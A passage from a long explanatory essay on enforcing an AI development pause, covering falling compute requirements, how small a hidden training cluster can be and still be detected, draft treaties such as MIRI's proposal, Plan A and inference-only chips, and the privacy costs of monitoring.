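These periods start when someone has trained the model in question. If the first dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, reaching the same small machine takes another two years if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, or another ten months if it falls by a factor of 16. The calculation also assumes that this rate stays constant throughout, and there is a good reason to doubt that.

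#### Gains that appear only at large scale

Earlier work implied that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced this gain. They removed individual improvements from small models and retrained the models to see how much worse they became. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements in the research literature added less than another tenfold, leaving the total below 100-fold.

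Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. Suppose a method halves the compute needed for a small training run but cuts the compute needed for an enormous one by 99 per cent. A researcher who measures progress at the frontier would record a hundredfold gain, while somebody with a few chips would get only a twofold one. Counting effects like this, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain at the scale of the largest models in 2023.

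For small training runs, a 100-fold gain over 11 years averages only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold reduction in the hardware needed would take 22 years, or 12 if chips also doubled in speed every two years.

This seems too slow as a forecast, because the study stops in 2023 and small models have improved quickly since then. But much of that improvement may come from distillation and from training small models on far more text, which help people run AI on small machines but not train it there. Gundlach and colleagues' result is a good reason not to apply the frontier's rate to a group with ten chips. Something like the catch-up rate may be realistic if the group has a stronger model to copy, but even 3 times a year could be too fast if it has to work alone.

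### What the brain shows about the limit

None of these trends shows how far the hardware requirement will eventually fall. The brain runs on 20 watts, and one H100 can draw 35 times as much. The LessWrong thread cited the brain as proof that small hardware could be enough, but the brain doesn't show that silicon chips can be as efficient, or that anyone will learn how to make them so.

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. He used several methods, such as counting the signals that pass between neurons and comparing parts of the visual system with artificial networks that do similar work. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough, and put most of his probability between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. He thought it unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

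At the useful speed assumed in the opening section, about two H100s can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a little over 200 can perform 10¹⁷, the top of the range. A person who learns for 20 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second uses about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which 43 H100s could perform in a year. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person, training it would therefore take a few dozen chips instead of many thousands.

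Memory might be a bigger obstacle than speed. The brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons. At one byte each, they would take up 100,000 gigabytes, or the memory of 1,250 H100s. Much of this storage may be redundant, since biological connections are noisy and people don't seem to learn nearly that much information, but nobody knows how much a machine could do without.

#### Byrnes's case for very small hardware

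Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks that the eventual requirement could be much lower than the trends in language models suggest. In his essay series *Foom & Doom* (2025) and earlier writing, he argues roughly as follows:

1. People learn to do new and difficult things from far less data than language models need, so there is a much more efficient way to learn.
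2. The human genome is small and has to describe the whole body, so the brain's basic learning method can't be enormously complicated.
3. Researchers could discover a method like this and run it on chips directly, without imitating each neuron.
4. An AI built this way could match a person on something like a single gaming GPU, and would need little extra engineering to go further.

If Byrnes is right, training a dangerous AI would take little more hardware than running one, and a small group could do both without a large cluster. Limits on large training runs wouldn't stop such a group, whether one country or every country adopted them.

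The most obvious objection is that nobody has such a method. Researchers have looked to the brain for ideas for decades, but the methods that eventually worked best were those that made good use of more compute. Evolution may also have done much of the learning in advance. The genome is too small to store much detailed knowledge, but it could contain many useful settings that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

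Even if the method exists, its first version would probably be inefficient. Finding the method might take many large experiments, and an AI that could in principle work on one card might need a data centre until someone has refined it. Byrnes expects the refinement to be quick. That could happen if a powerful AI trained on a large cluster worked out an efficient design that smaller machines could then use. In that case, preventing the large AI would also delay the small one.

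The brain is good evidence that small hardware will one day be enough, but it is almost no help in predicting when. Byrnes's argument supports an early date as a possibility, but not as the most likely outcome. It should worry supporters of any pause that relies on counting chips, whether the pause covers every country or only some.

### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that better efficiency has two simultaneous effects. The access effect makes it cheaper to train a model to a given level, so more people can do it. The performance effect lets everyone, including those with the largest budgets, train a better model for the same money.

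Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, and that a large company has exactly this much compute while a small group has 10²³ FLOP. If the requirement falls by a factor of 6 each year, the small group can train such a model in 5.1 years. By then, the company can use its original budget to train a model that would have taken 10³¹ FLOP with today's methods. The company still has 10,000 times as much compute as the small group and has probably encountered newer dangers in the meantime.

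The large developers therefore give early warning, provided they test their models well and share what they find. In this example, everyone else would have about five years to prepare before a small group could train an equally capable model, or 3.3 years if the hardware needed shrinks 16-fold each year. The example holds each budget constant and treats new methods as reaching everyone at the same time. In practice, large companies have increased their budgets quickly and kept some methods secret, which gives the world more time.

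But Pilz and colleagues assume that people can use only models they have trained themselves. If a developer publishes the weights, the warning time may shrink from years to months. By AISI's figures, defenders had four to seven months before open models became about as good at hacking as the best closed ones. Epoch AI's averages and Osman's forecast suggest a delay of six to 22 months for models that fit on a gaming card. These delays matter more for near-term preparation than the yearly rate of progress in training, and developers could lengthen them considerably by securing or withholding weights.

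#### Using the lead for defence

Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their lead to protect everyone else. Their stronger models could find and stop attacks by weaker ones, and they could run many more copies. The argument that large, well-aligned systems should police small ones relies on this. The performance effect gives it some support, because large systems can keep improving beyond the level that small hardware has reached, as long as progress continues.

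A lead in capability helps less where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein-prediction model that can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. A lead also helps less when performance reaches a ceiling. If a certain level of skill is enough to cause a disaster and more skill barely improves the defence, the small group eventually gets all the skill it needs, while the large developer gains little from being ahead.

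How a pause affects this process depends on who pauses. Under an EU-only pause, American companies would still be the first to meet most new dangers, so the warning would hardly change. Under a US-only or joint pause, the access effect would continue abroad while the paused companies stopped building stronger models. Those companies could still use their chips to run more copies of existing models for defence, and their own training runs would create no new danger. How much such a pause would slow the access effect depends on who produces the improvements.

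If a US-only or joint pause outlasted the American lead, the next dangerous capability would probably appear first in a Chinese model. The best Chinese models are often open-weight, so the world might get no warning between the capability's discovery and its publication. Moonshot's decision to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests Chinese developers may become more cautious about this. An agreement to test new models before releasing their weights would preserve some warning even if China didn't join the pause.

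## Studies of how small a hidden AI project can be and still be found

One commenter in the LessWrong thread guessed that authorities could fairly easily track clusters of 1,000 GPUs or more. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are less optimistic, concluding in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to conceal them, but that the chances of detection drop sharply below that size.

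Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs:

- **Preventing escape:** keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work.
- **Controlling new supply:** making sure that every new AI chip goes to a monitored site.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

Smaller training runs don't make evasion much harder to prevent, because inspectors watch each chip whatever the size of the run. They can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check the results. If they still have doubts, they can switch the chips off. Enforcement does cost more when more people can break the rules.

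The supply of new AI chips is also fairly easy to control, because few companies produce them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced ones, ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and three companies make the fast memory the chips use. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. A secret chip factory might become feasible once dangerous AI needs only a few chips, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

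Of the three jobs, detecting hidden capacity becomes unmanageable as hardware needs fall. The other two can't make up for it, because inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. However, if governments track all new chips, they have to find the hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

### What makes a data centre visible

Large data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment and electricity use. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis.

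| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Power use | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hotels and hospitals | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need access to the airspace and, like satellites, can photograph only the outside of a site. Getting electricity records requires power companies to cooperate, and millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about as much power as 100 H100s. Staff and business records reveal less about smaller sites, which employ fewer people and attract less attention.

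The 10,000 figure is imprecise. It relies heavily on a program by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. The sample included nothing between about 3 and 10 MW, so it can't show where in that range recognition starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

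Concealment could let larger projects escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors couldn't fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They also use production figures to estimate a rough ceiling on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

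The study covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. This gap matters because the small-hardware objection is partly about those machines. If gaming cards became good enough to train a dangerous model, a complete register of AI chips wouldn't be enough to prevent someone from training one.

#### What 10,000 chips can train

In a year, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They could train the one-trillion-parameter model from the opening section in a little over eight months. Leading models now take more computation than that. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

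Otto and Koopmanschap (2026) conclude in *Is a pause enforceable?* that a pause seems enforceable as long as training takes more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Training a model like Astra takes at least ten times that many, but this margin would be small or nonexistent if someone could conceal 100,000.

None of these methods would find people who only run a finished model, since even a site with 100 H100s looks ordinary from the outside. Enforcement therefore has to prevent the training of a dangerous model, or at least keep its weights from spreading.

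### The draft treaty: low limits and restricted research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. The US and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

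These limits are very low. About 70 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and 10,000 can do it in two and a half days. Even DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the treaty would also require monitoring for groups of chips equivalent to 16 H100s.

Nobody can enforce a low limit on training compute by looking for unusual buildings. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or (in two cases) 10²⁷ FLOP. Only a run that broke the highest limit would need more than 10,000 H100 chips for a year. The draft treaty relies instead on finding the chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers.

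Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods get more capability from the same compute. A low limit also leaves more time to catch a cheater. *AI Breakout Time* argues that each generation of models speeds up work on the next, so the last stretch before dangerous AI is the fastest. But the treaty would let people keep using current AI, including models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A cheater could get help from those models, which makes the safety margin smaller than the training limit suggests.

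The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. This would slow the improvements that reduce how much hardware dangerous AI needs. Interviews and whistleblowers would help verify compliance, but the restrictions would probably be much harder to enforce than limits on chips, because some useful research needs only a few people and modest equipment. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that the spread of hardware could make it unworkable if they adopted it later.

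### Plan A: finishing before the limit arrives

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a detailed scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). According to Gan, the US and China make an agreement in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Before the pause, AI would keep improving under a capability ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries.

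The two governments would move existing chips into data centres that each could inspect, and would send new chips there directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario's text, says the governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare.

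Public researchers have traced much smaller shares than these. Governments could demand customer records and send inspectors, so they should do better, but nobody has tried this on the scale Plan A requires.

The plan assumes that China hides the rest. In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide. The project would be 50 times as large as a facility at Koopmanschap and Barten's limit for detection without concealment. Even so, according to Astral Codex Ten, it would have so little compute that it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. If half the world's chips are used for AI research, the covert project has about one two-hundredth of the research compute.

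A treaty can work even if some chips are never found, as long as any hidden project progresses slowly enough that the openly monitored ones can finish their safety work first. *How to Catch a GPU* sets a stricter test, in which one undetected facility above the compute limit counts as a failure.

Plan A's estimate of more than a decade is quite uncertain. The plan would require companies to publish their research methods, which a covert project could use. It tries to limit this by relying more on additional chips than on better methods for progress. *Additional Research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. Gan also found that a secret project catches up faster when compute keeps growing, though this is less of a concern if the project has only the chips it hid at the start.

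Plan A does not permanently solve the problem of dangerous AI running on small hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten, deals between countries that distrust each other become impossible once anyone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of computer a university might own. Governments could slow progress toward that point with little effort, but stopping it might require measures that look authoritarian. The plan is therefore to solve the main safety problems within a decade or two, before enforcement fails.

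#### Should governments restrict publication?

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A thought the plan left out the greatest danger: that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance and make it a crime to spread it.

The AI Futures Project answered that restrictions on publication would have benefits but would also make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks and developers' safety claims. Another participant pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both knew the method, each could secretly use it. The restrictions might therefore keep the method from private groups without making the agreement between the governments safe.

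Another proposal in the same discussion was to restrict the supply of chips but let research on methods continue. Its supporter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. This is a personal estimate with no published calculation. Plan A has a weakness by the same reasoning, because more chips give researchers more chances to find methods that need fewer chips.

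### The hardwired pause: chips that can't train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed enforcing an AI pause through chip design. Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but would be impractical for training new ones. Some could have one approved model's weights permanently built in.

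Existing chips could still be used for training, so governments would have to register most of them, verify that nobody trained on them, and gradually replace them. Fithian and Holliday, writing with economist Barry Eichengreen in the Indian newspaper Mint, say that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They acknowledge that someone training a small model on one computer might be impossible to detect. But going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the owner would have to disguise what the chips were doing.

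That argument is strong at the start of a pause and weaker after ten years. Suppose a model worth preventing takes 100,000 chips to train today and a hidden project can have 10,000. If the number of chips required falls threefold each year, the hidden project will have enough after about two years, and two chips will be enough after ten. For the pause to work for ten years, the requirement could fall by a factor of no more than about 1.26 a year, or about 1.58 if the model takes a million chips today.

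AI methods would probably improve more slowly during a hardwired pause, because researchers would have fewer chips to test new ones on. Many past improvements also helped large training runs much more than small ones. But a ten-year pause would need a large slowdown, so it probably depends as much on what happens to AI research as on control of the chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday recognise that better methods would make cheating easier to hide. They also say that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips.

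### What a country could do without the others

All three plans need both the US and China to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That figure seems to measure how long ago US companies were at the Chinese company's current level, not how long the Chinese company would take to catch up. They think even a US-China agreement would gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries.

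In a partial pause, developers in countries that haven't joined can work openly. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million AI chips to China, more than 100 times their detection limit. But if China isn't part of the pause, finding those chips doesn't stop anyone from using them.

Governments still need to detect hidden projects at home, which should be easier because they can inspect buildings, demand electricity records and question companies. Fithian points out that an American business that buys $10 million of computer equipment will almost certainly report it to the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. That amount buys only about 330 chips at $30,000 each. Records could therefore reveal some clusters far too small for satellites to recognise, though they work best for chips that companies bought openly.

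A US-only pause could also begin with a much simpler rule than any of the three international plans. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could temporarily require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Inspectors would then only need to check that nobody was training models, not judge whether a particular training run was safe.

The US could also use satellites to watch large Chinese data centres without China's permission. The pictures would show how much capacity China had built, which could help American officials decide when to end a pause, but they would show very little about how good China's models were.

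#### Controlling other countries' chips

The US and its allies could control new supply far more fully than they could do the other two jobs, because most of the important companies are in their territory. China still makes few advanced AI chips. IFP estimates its 2026 production at 1 to 2 per cent of America's. To keep that production low, IFP recommends banning exports to China of an older but still important type of chip-printing machine and enforcing the limits on fast memory more strictly.

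These measures could slow Chinese AI development during an American pause, but they couldn't stop it, because China would keep the chips it already has. Fithian told Nautilus that a country determined to continue could "at least be slowed down a lot", but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than getting it to agree. Holliday thought that the US could pause alone for a while and that this might interest China in joining, but the paper doesn't study that case.

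A hardwired rule could have unusually wide effects if the US adopted it alone. If American companies could make only chips limited to inference, including for export, developers in Europe and the Gulf would also lose their main source of new training chips. That would make it harder for American developers to relocate. However, developers could still train on existing chips, and Chinese manufacturers or new competitors would have a strong reason to supply new training chips.

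The EU has less control by itself. Its main source of control is still ASML, whose only supplier of the necessary mirrors, Zeiss, is in Germany, but limits on new equipment would take years to affect the number of chips. A joint pause could combine European control of equipment with American control of chip design, but it would still need cooperation from Taiwan and South Korea, where companies make most of the chips and much of the memory.

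### The cost to privacy and liberty

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to critics who have called Plan A's chip rules an Orwellian dystopia. It says the rules cover chip factories, their customers and data centres, and compares them with American rules for medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but which most other people hardly notice. Its guess is that chip prices would rise by a few per cent and that the industry would go from about average to among the most heavily regulated.

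Plan A wouldn't require a licence for a laptop or a phone. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could secretly organise that many. If consumer hardware grew to about twice its current level, governments might limit production or require chips that can't train AI. The plan would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, which Astral Codex Ten accepts is a real loss of freedom.

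This argument is a good answer to the claim that chip regulation must begin with mass surveillance, but it is much less convincing about what happens later. If training becomes 100 times more efficient, by the same calculation a hidden project would need only 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of the world's phones and computers, and specialised chips would also be much easier to hide.

The number of places to search would rise quickly as officials looked for projects that used less power. There are probably around a thousand data centres that use more than 10 MW, and officials could visit them all. At 0.1 MW, the search would extend to millions of ordinary commercial buildings. If officials checked a million of them with a test that wrongly flagged one in a hundred, they would have 10,000 innocent sites to investigate. Below 0.1 MW, they would have to monitor computers in homes and small offices. They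 would also face the problem Puri found, that many legitimate jobs need more compute than harmful ones.

Some proposals include monitoring researchers as well as machines. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a system that would let American and Chinese inspectors enter leading AI companies and read their internal messages, work logs and code. This would be very intrusive, but only for the staff of a few companies. MIRI's research restrictions could also apply to universities and independent researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the risk is greater without it.

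The case for monitoring small machines is especially weak in a partial pause. A country would restrict its own citizens' privacy to prevent small training runs while developers abroad openly carried out much larger ones. Monitoring large clusters would still be worthwhile, because it would stop most domestic frontier work with only a modest loss of privacy. Extending monitoring much further would make little sense until the countries with the largest remaining clusters had joined the pause.

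## Projections of how a partial pause changes the date of small-hardware AI

A pause delays dangerous AI on small hardware only if it slows the improvements in methods and chips that reduce the hardware needed. Some research on methods needs only a few chips, so it could continue after large-scale work stops. Estimates of how much would continue differ widely, and nobody has tested them with an actual pause.

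### Freezing compute in the AI Futures Model

In a 2026 forum exchange about banning new data centres, one participant ran the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses to forecast AI progress from the growth of compute and research staff. With the participant's settings, an automated coder (AI that fully automates software engineering) arrives in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the automated coder arrives in 2039 and superintelligence more than five years after that. Getting from the start of 2027 to the automated coder then takes about twelve years instead of three, so progress is about four times slower.

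Roughly half of that progress would have come from larger training runs, which the freeze prevents. The other half would have come from better software, which slows to about half its normal speed. The participant explained the second figure as follows:

1. Compute for experiments is growing about threefold a year and the number of researchers about twofold. Without a freeze, the project expects these rates to fall to 2 and 1.5 by 2030.
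2. Going by interviews and surveys, ten times as much experimental compute raises research effort 2.5-fold. A hundred times as many people raises it about threefold.
3. Compute therefore multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 each year, and extra people multiply it by 1.1 to 1.2. About 70 per cent of the growth in effort comes from compute.
4. Without that growth, the pace of software progress gradually falls towards 30 per cent of normal. Over the first 12 years it averages about half.

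Developers keep the chips they already have, so the fall is gradual and the length of the delay depends heavily on when the freeze starts. A freeze at the start of 2029 delays the automated coder by only about a year, to March 2031.

Another participant had already reached the same factor of four by guessing that about half of algorithmic progress depends on scaling up hardware. Others were less optimistic, and one thought that ending all processor production worldwide would lengthen the timeline by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

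The factor of four is too high for small hardware. A group with ten chips gets no benefit from other people's larger training runs, so a pause delays it only by slowing the improvement in methods, by a factor of two. If methods normally improve threefold a year, a thousandfold reduction in the compute needed takes a little over six years. At half speed, it takes between 12 and 13 years. Even this halving assumes that compute stops growing everywhere, which a partial pause can't ensure.

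### How much better methods depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a much stronger dependence. In their model, methods improve at a rate proportional to

*A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*.

*A* is the efficiency of current methods, and *E* is the compute researchers use for experiments. *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how strongly extra experimental compute speeds up research. The equation doesn't include researchers' labour.

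If *E* stops growing, methods keep improving but at a falling rate. The solution to the equation is that efficiency after *t* years is (1 + *βgt*)^(1/*β*) times its starting level, where *g* is its growth rate when the freeze begins, about 1.1 for a threefold yearly improvement. The thousandfold reduction then takes about 14 years if *β* is 0.2, 56 years if it is 0.5 and 900 years if it is 1. These values are only examples, but they show that the date depends heavily on *β*, which nobody has measured well.

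Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI progress will slow rather than stop, because OpenAI's own spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. They measure progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. With slower compute growth, AI that completes month-long tasks at a 50 per cent success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years.

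Those dates start from a trend in which time horizons double every seven months. METR, which measures them, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). With faster growth, AI would pass more of these milestones before compute growth slowed, so the delays would be shorter.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the language models use the same methods but different amounts of training compute, and time horizons rose with compute roughly as the model predicts. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but doesn't test whether better methods depend on experimental compute, the assumption that matters most for small hardware.

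#### Can researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether companies can do the same research with more people and less compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies used far more of it per researcher.

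The simplest version of the calculation gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that when researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2.6 per cent more compute per researcher. People and compute would then be easy to substitute. But frontier models also grew, so researchers needed larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers would not help without extra experiments.

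The data can't show which version is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and suggests giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

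Whether labour can replace experiments matters more as AI takes over research. If it can, AI researchers running on existing chips could make up for much of the compute that a pause takes away.

#### Inventing a method and benefiting from it

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each. A limit of either eight H100s or the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could now do in a day.

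These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at large scale, so they understate the compute the inventions required, but researchers under a limit would probably use their compute more carefully. The amount of hardware used to develop a typical improvement has also roughly doubled each year, and if that trend continues, it will reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A limit that would have made little difference to past research could therefore hold back future research much more.

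Inventing the transformer took little compute, but most of its benefit came later, as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2017, and 352 times at the typical amount in 2023. In a revised version of their paper, they lower the total efficiency gain they can explain from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold, and attribute 88 per cent of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help large training runs most. Researchers limited to small runs might not notice such a change. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress.

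Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested two kinds of method on small models. Methods that work at any scale together made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. Methods designed for large scale made the smallest models worse, and this disadvantage disappeared only as the models grew. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits would slow progress but not stop it.

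Someone with ten chips needs methods that work at small scale, and a pause on large clusters would do less to stop their discovery. That suggests a pause would affect small-hardware AI less than the frontier. But people with few chips also gain from distilling large models, and places where development stopped would no longer supply better ones. The forum participant's guess of one half is a reasonable central figure, though the true value could be much higher or lower.

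### Progress that a limit on compute would miss

Some opponents of a pause expect the hardware needed for dangerous AI to keep shrinking until a home computer is enough. One forum commenter predicted that even if every large training run and new data centre in the world stopped, AI able to improve itself would become possible in small data centres, then on home servers and then on ordinary computers, all within ten years. Governments would have to control ever smaller machines and eventually confiscate some of them.

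The ten-year figure assumes that research hardly slows. One reply in the 2026 exchange was that people could probably shrink a known recipe for superintelligence to fit one data centre if they had ten years to study it, but that discovering the recipe with so little hardware would be much harder. This is a good reason to doubt the ten-year figure under a worldwide halt, but a weaker one under a partial pause, because someone in a country that has not paused could discover the recipe on a large cluster.

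#### Restricting research and chips

Governments could also restrict the research itself. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that they would probably have to do so to restrain AI for more than a few months. Governments could hardly reverse an advance in methods once researchers had made it. Barnett builds on MIRI's draft treaty and favours narrow restrictions on research that raises general AI capabilities.

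Fairly few people can advance the frontier, which makes limits on research easier to enforce. But Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that rules for people would do little once AI systems can do the research. Countries that refuse to cooperate are a particularly serious problem for a partial pause. If the US banned efficiency research at American laboratories, Chinese laboratories could continue it and publish the results for everyone to use.

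Participants in another forum discussion debated how intrusive such rules would be. One compared them with controls on nuclear weapons research and thought that stopping large-scale investment would be enough, since independent researchers wouldn't develop dangerous AI soon. Governments could also stop chips from improving, or require AI chips costing more than about $1,000 to run only approved software, as phones and game consoles do. Others replied that a far more efficient method might come from inexpensive theoretical work, and that many ordinary uses need the same kind of hardware.

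The US and its allies could probably slow progress in chips more easily than progress in methods, since anyone can read a published paper. However, slower chip progress would only modestly delay small-hardware AI if methods keep improving. If methods improve threefold a year and chips double in speed every two years, the number of chips needed falls a thousandfold in about 4.8 years. If chips stopped improving completely, this would take 6.3 years.

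#### Longer inference and better software

Developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one, by letting it reason for longer, running it several times or giving it better software for using tools and checking its work. If a model gets half its answers right and a program can recognise a correct answer, at least one of two independent attempts will be right 75 per cent of the time. One forum essay cited early evidence that written instructions for particular tasks raise AI agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points. Its author thought all such techniques together might make a fixed model only two or three times as capable.

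Longer inference is hardest to use on small hardware, because a slow machine takes twice as long to make two attempts as to make one. Barnett notes that if models become dangerous only with a lot of inference, users may need large clusters that authorities already monitor.

Better software around a model is harder to control because it is ordinary code and text, and it works with open-weight models in any country. But people would write most of it with or without a pause, so it brings forward the date of small-hardware AI in both cases. It shortens the delay from a pause only if the pause leads developers to work on it more, which seems likely at companies that can't train new models.

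### Overhang

Companies could put the extra effort into buying chips and inventing methods that they aren't yet allowed to use at full scale. Critics fear that capability would then jump when the pause ended. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* imagined a three-year pause during which Nvidia released three new generations of graphics cards. If each was four times as fast as the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after the pause as before it.

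An estimate of 64-fold growth in compute over three years is very high. Barnett cites an Epoch AI figure that training performance per dollar has improved by about 1.3 times a year, which would give 2.2 times as much compute for the same money after three years. The number of chips could still grow much faster if paused companies kept buying them. Gan assumed that compute quadruples each year, which gives 64-fold growth in three years. Governments could prevent most of that compute overhang by limiting chip purchases during the pause, or have it used up slowly by capping how many chips a company may devote to training afterwards.

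The date also depends on how much research the pause allows. If a pause covers only the largest training runs and all other work continues, researchers will develop nearly as many new methods as they would have without it. If compute stops growing everywhere, many of those methods won't be developed. In the AI Futures Model, the last stage, from automated coder to superintelligence, also slows while compute growth is frozen.

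*Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that a pause does net harm from the weaker claim that it helps less than a simple estimate suggests. An overhang clearly supports the weaker claim. To support the claim of net harm, critics need to show that the jump after a pause adds more danger than the pause removed, which depends on what safety researchers did during the pause and how fast the restart is.

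A stock of unused chips in American data centres makes little direct difference to small-hardware AI, since a group with ten chips can't use those chips. Unused methods matter more if they also work at small scale and companies publish them or have them stolen. An EU-only pause would build up a negligible stock of either.

### An illustration with four cases

The following calculation shows how leakage changes the delay. Its inputs are assumptions, not measurements. They apply to one year of a pause and to the improvement in methods that makes small hardware sufficient:

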